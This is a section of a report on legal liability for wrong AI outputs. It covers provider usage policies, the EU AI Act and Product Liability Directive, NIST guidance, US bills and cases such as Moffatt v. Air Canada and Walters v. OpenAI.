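Anthropic may warn developers who break its policy, slow or limit their access, or cut them off. OpenAI may also withdraw access, and allows appeals. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, according to the help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The page's examples are attempts at misuse, such as fraud and bypassing safety protections, not a developer's failure to have a person review outputs.

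A provider would struggle to tell when a developer has skipped review. It can see a request for legal advice and the reply, but not whether a lawyer read the reply before the client did. None of the three policies includes figures on how many developers have lost access for skipping review, so there is little reason to assume the requirement does much more than give the provider grounds to act after something has gone wrong.

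Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to get approval before launching an application, according to its policy changelog. In November 2022, it also stopped requiring them to register their applications and switched to monitoring for violations. It still requires advance approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

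### The EU AI Act

Contracts bind only the parties to them, and the refund customer has no contract with the model provider. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties regardless of contract terms. Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever puts the finished system on the market under its own name, usually the application developer. The Act calls the company behind a model such as GPT or Claude the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

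| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53 | Model provider | Give developers documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations | Since August 2025 |
| 13 | Developer of a high-risk system | Give the deploying organisation instructions for use, including the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Developer of a high-risk system | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 |
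| 26 | Deploying organisation | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign competent people with the authority to oversee it | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The deadline for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. The deadline for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

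Article 53 gives developers some of the information they lack about models, but perhaps not the most useful part. Providers must supply documentation that lets developers understand the model's limitations. The Act's list of minimum contents covers intended tasks, input and output formats, technical integration and training data. It doesn't include error rates by subject or calibrated confidence scores, so a provider might comply without supplying either.

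Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of this bias and to disregard or override the system's output. Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, since the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study did poorly when given faulty advice. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers accept, but a developer could measure this to show that its oversight works.

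Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that no developer controls, such as whom a hospital appoints to oversee a system. To comply, the hospital must appoint someone who has the training, authority and support to do the job. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose can also become the system's provider, as the Act defines the term, and take on the developer's duties.

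Many of the cases in this report fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's list covers AI that helps a judge research the law, but not the same kind of tool in a law firm. An airline's refund assistant isn't on the list either. For that chatbot, the main relevant duty is in Article 50, which requires that people be informed they are dealing with an AI, and the customer in the refund case probably knew that already.

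### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines. Someone who wants compensation needs another law, and the revised Product Liability Directive is the most relevant new one. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under rules dating from 1985.

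The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers makers of components. Suppose a developer builds a drug-dose assistant on a provider's model, and a defect in the model leads to a wrong dose that injures a patient. The patient could sue the developer as the manufacturer and the model provider as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. Neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her.

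The model provider has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. A developer who used the system prompt to tell the model never to express doubt might therefore bear the loss alone. This defence nearly matches each company's liability to what it controls.

A wrong answer may not count as a product defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive also states in its preamble that information is not a product. The developer of a dose assistant could argue that its software worked normally but gave out bad information. A patient harmed by a wrong dose would reply that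 giving correct doses is the software's whole function. Her argument seems better than the developer's for a specialised medical tool, but weaker for a general chatbot.

The directive wouldn't help the refund customer in any case, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unrefunded fare. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI on grounds of fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for lost money therefore depend on each country's contract, consumer and negligence law.

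### Guidance and legislation in the United States

In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published NIST AI 600-1, a profile of generative AI risks. Its twelve risks include "confabulation", its word for hallucination, and "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance and automation bias. The profile suggests many precautions and sorts them by task, such as testing or deployment, but doesn't assign them to model providers or developers. Following it is voluntary, though a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

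Two Senate bills from 2025 would divide liability in nearly opposite ways. In both, "developer" can include a model provider. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the tool to serve a client. In exchange, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI developers, and also to a deploying organisation that substantially changed or deliberately misused the system.

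The first approach resembles De Chiara and colleagues' argument that professional users should be liable when it is important that they check the output. It depends on professionals doing that checking, and courts have caught enough lawyers citing invented cases to give reason to doubt that they will.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open whether the application developer or the model provider should pay.

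American courts may also apply the liability rules for component makers to model providers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot. The claims included one against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether either company was liable.

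### When a user may reasonably believe a chatbot

The best-known ruling against a deploying organisation is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept such requests after travel. Moffatt applied after his flight, and the airline refused.

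He claimed negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

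Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another isn't. By this reasoning, Moffatt's reliance was reasonable even though he could easily have checked. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't address the software's maker. The conversation took place in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But the reasoning didn't depend on the technology, and it would probably favour the refund customer too.

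In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on several separate grounds in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Walters as someone accused of embezzlement.

The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, the product carried warnings about false information, and he had seen it make errors before. He established fairly quickly that the claim was untrue and never published it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, noting its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. It declined to treat releasing a model that can make mistakes as negligence in itself. Finally, Walters hadn't shown any harm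 he could recover money for.

Neither ruling settles what happens when a user believes a false answer from the provider's own product. Walters was the subject of the false statement, and the user, Riehl, wasn't deceived by it. The outcome might have been different if Riehl had believed ChatGPT and printed the story. Courts elsewhere may also give warnings less weight. In September 2025, a regional court in Hamburg held xAI responsible for a false claim its chatbot Grok posted about the funding of Campact, a campaign group, and issued a preliminary injunction against the company.

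The two North American rulings suggest that warnings matter legally because they affect whether it was reasonable to believe the output. This creates an awkward incentive, because a disclaimer could make it harder for customers to recover their money even if few of them heed it. An airline that followed Anthropic's notice requirement would gain a possible defence. A court might not accept that defence from a company that sends customers to an assistant to learn the company's rules, and the court would be right to be sceptical.

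### Where a user may find nobody liable

| Instrument | Who mainly bears the burden | What a harmed user can get from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider contracts | Developer or deploying organisation, and the user of a provider's own app | Little or nothing |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model provider | No compensation directly |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Developer and deploying organisation | No compensation directly |
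| Product Liability Directive | Developer, and the model provider if the model is defective | Compensation for injury, property damage or lost data, but not for money alone |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Nothing directly |
| *Moffatt* | Deploying organisation | The money lost |
| *Walters* | The person harmed, where the reader had ample warning | Nothing |

The refund customer has a fairly good claim because she asked the airline about its own rule. Suppose she had asked ChatGPT instead, got the same false answer, cancelled, and lost the same $600. The airline would have told her nothing false. OpenAI would point to its warnings and to terms that put the risk on her, and if she used the free version in the United States, those terms would cap her claim at $100. European consumer law might limit those terms, but the Product Liability Directive wouldn't cover the fare.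 She would probably bear the whole loss.

A physical injury can also go uncompensated. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation that most careful doctors would also have believed, the doctor may not have been negligent. The hospital may not have been either, if it trained its staff and gave them time to review the software's recommendations. In a country without strict liability for such software, the patient would have to prove that the developer or the model provider was careless, even though both had tested the product and disclosed its error rate. The more convincing the wrong answer was, the easier it would be for the doctor to show that believing it was reasonable.

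A company whose mistakes cause thousands of small losses may pay for very few of them, even where it is clearly liable. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars. Most people who lose $50 to a wrong answer won't sue, and OpenAI's consumer terms bar users from joining a class action, though they can still go to small claims court.
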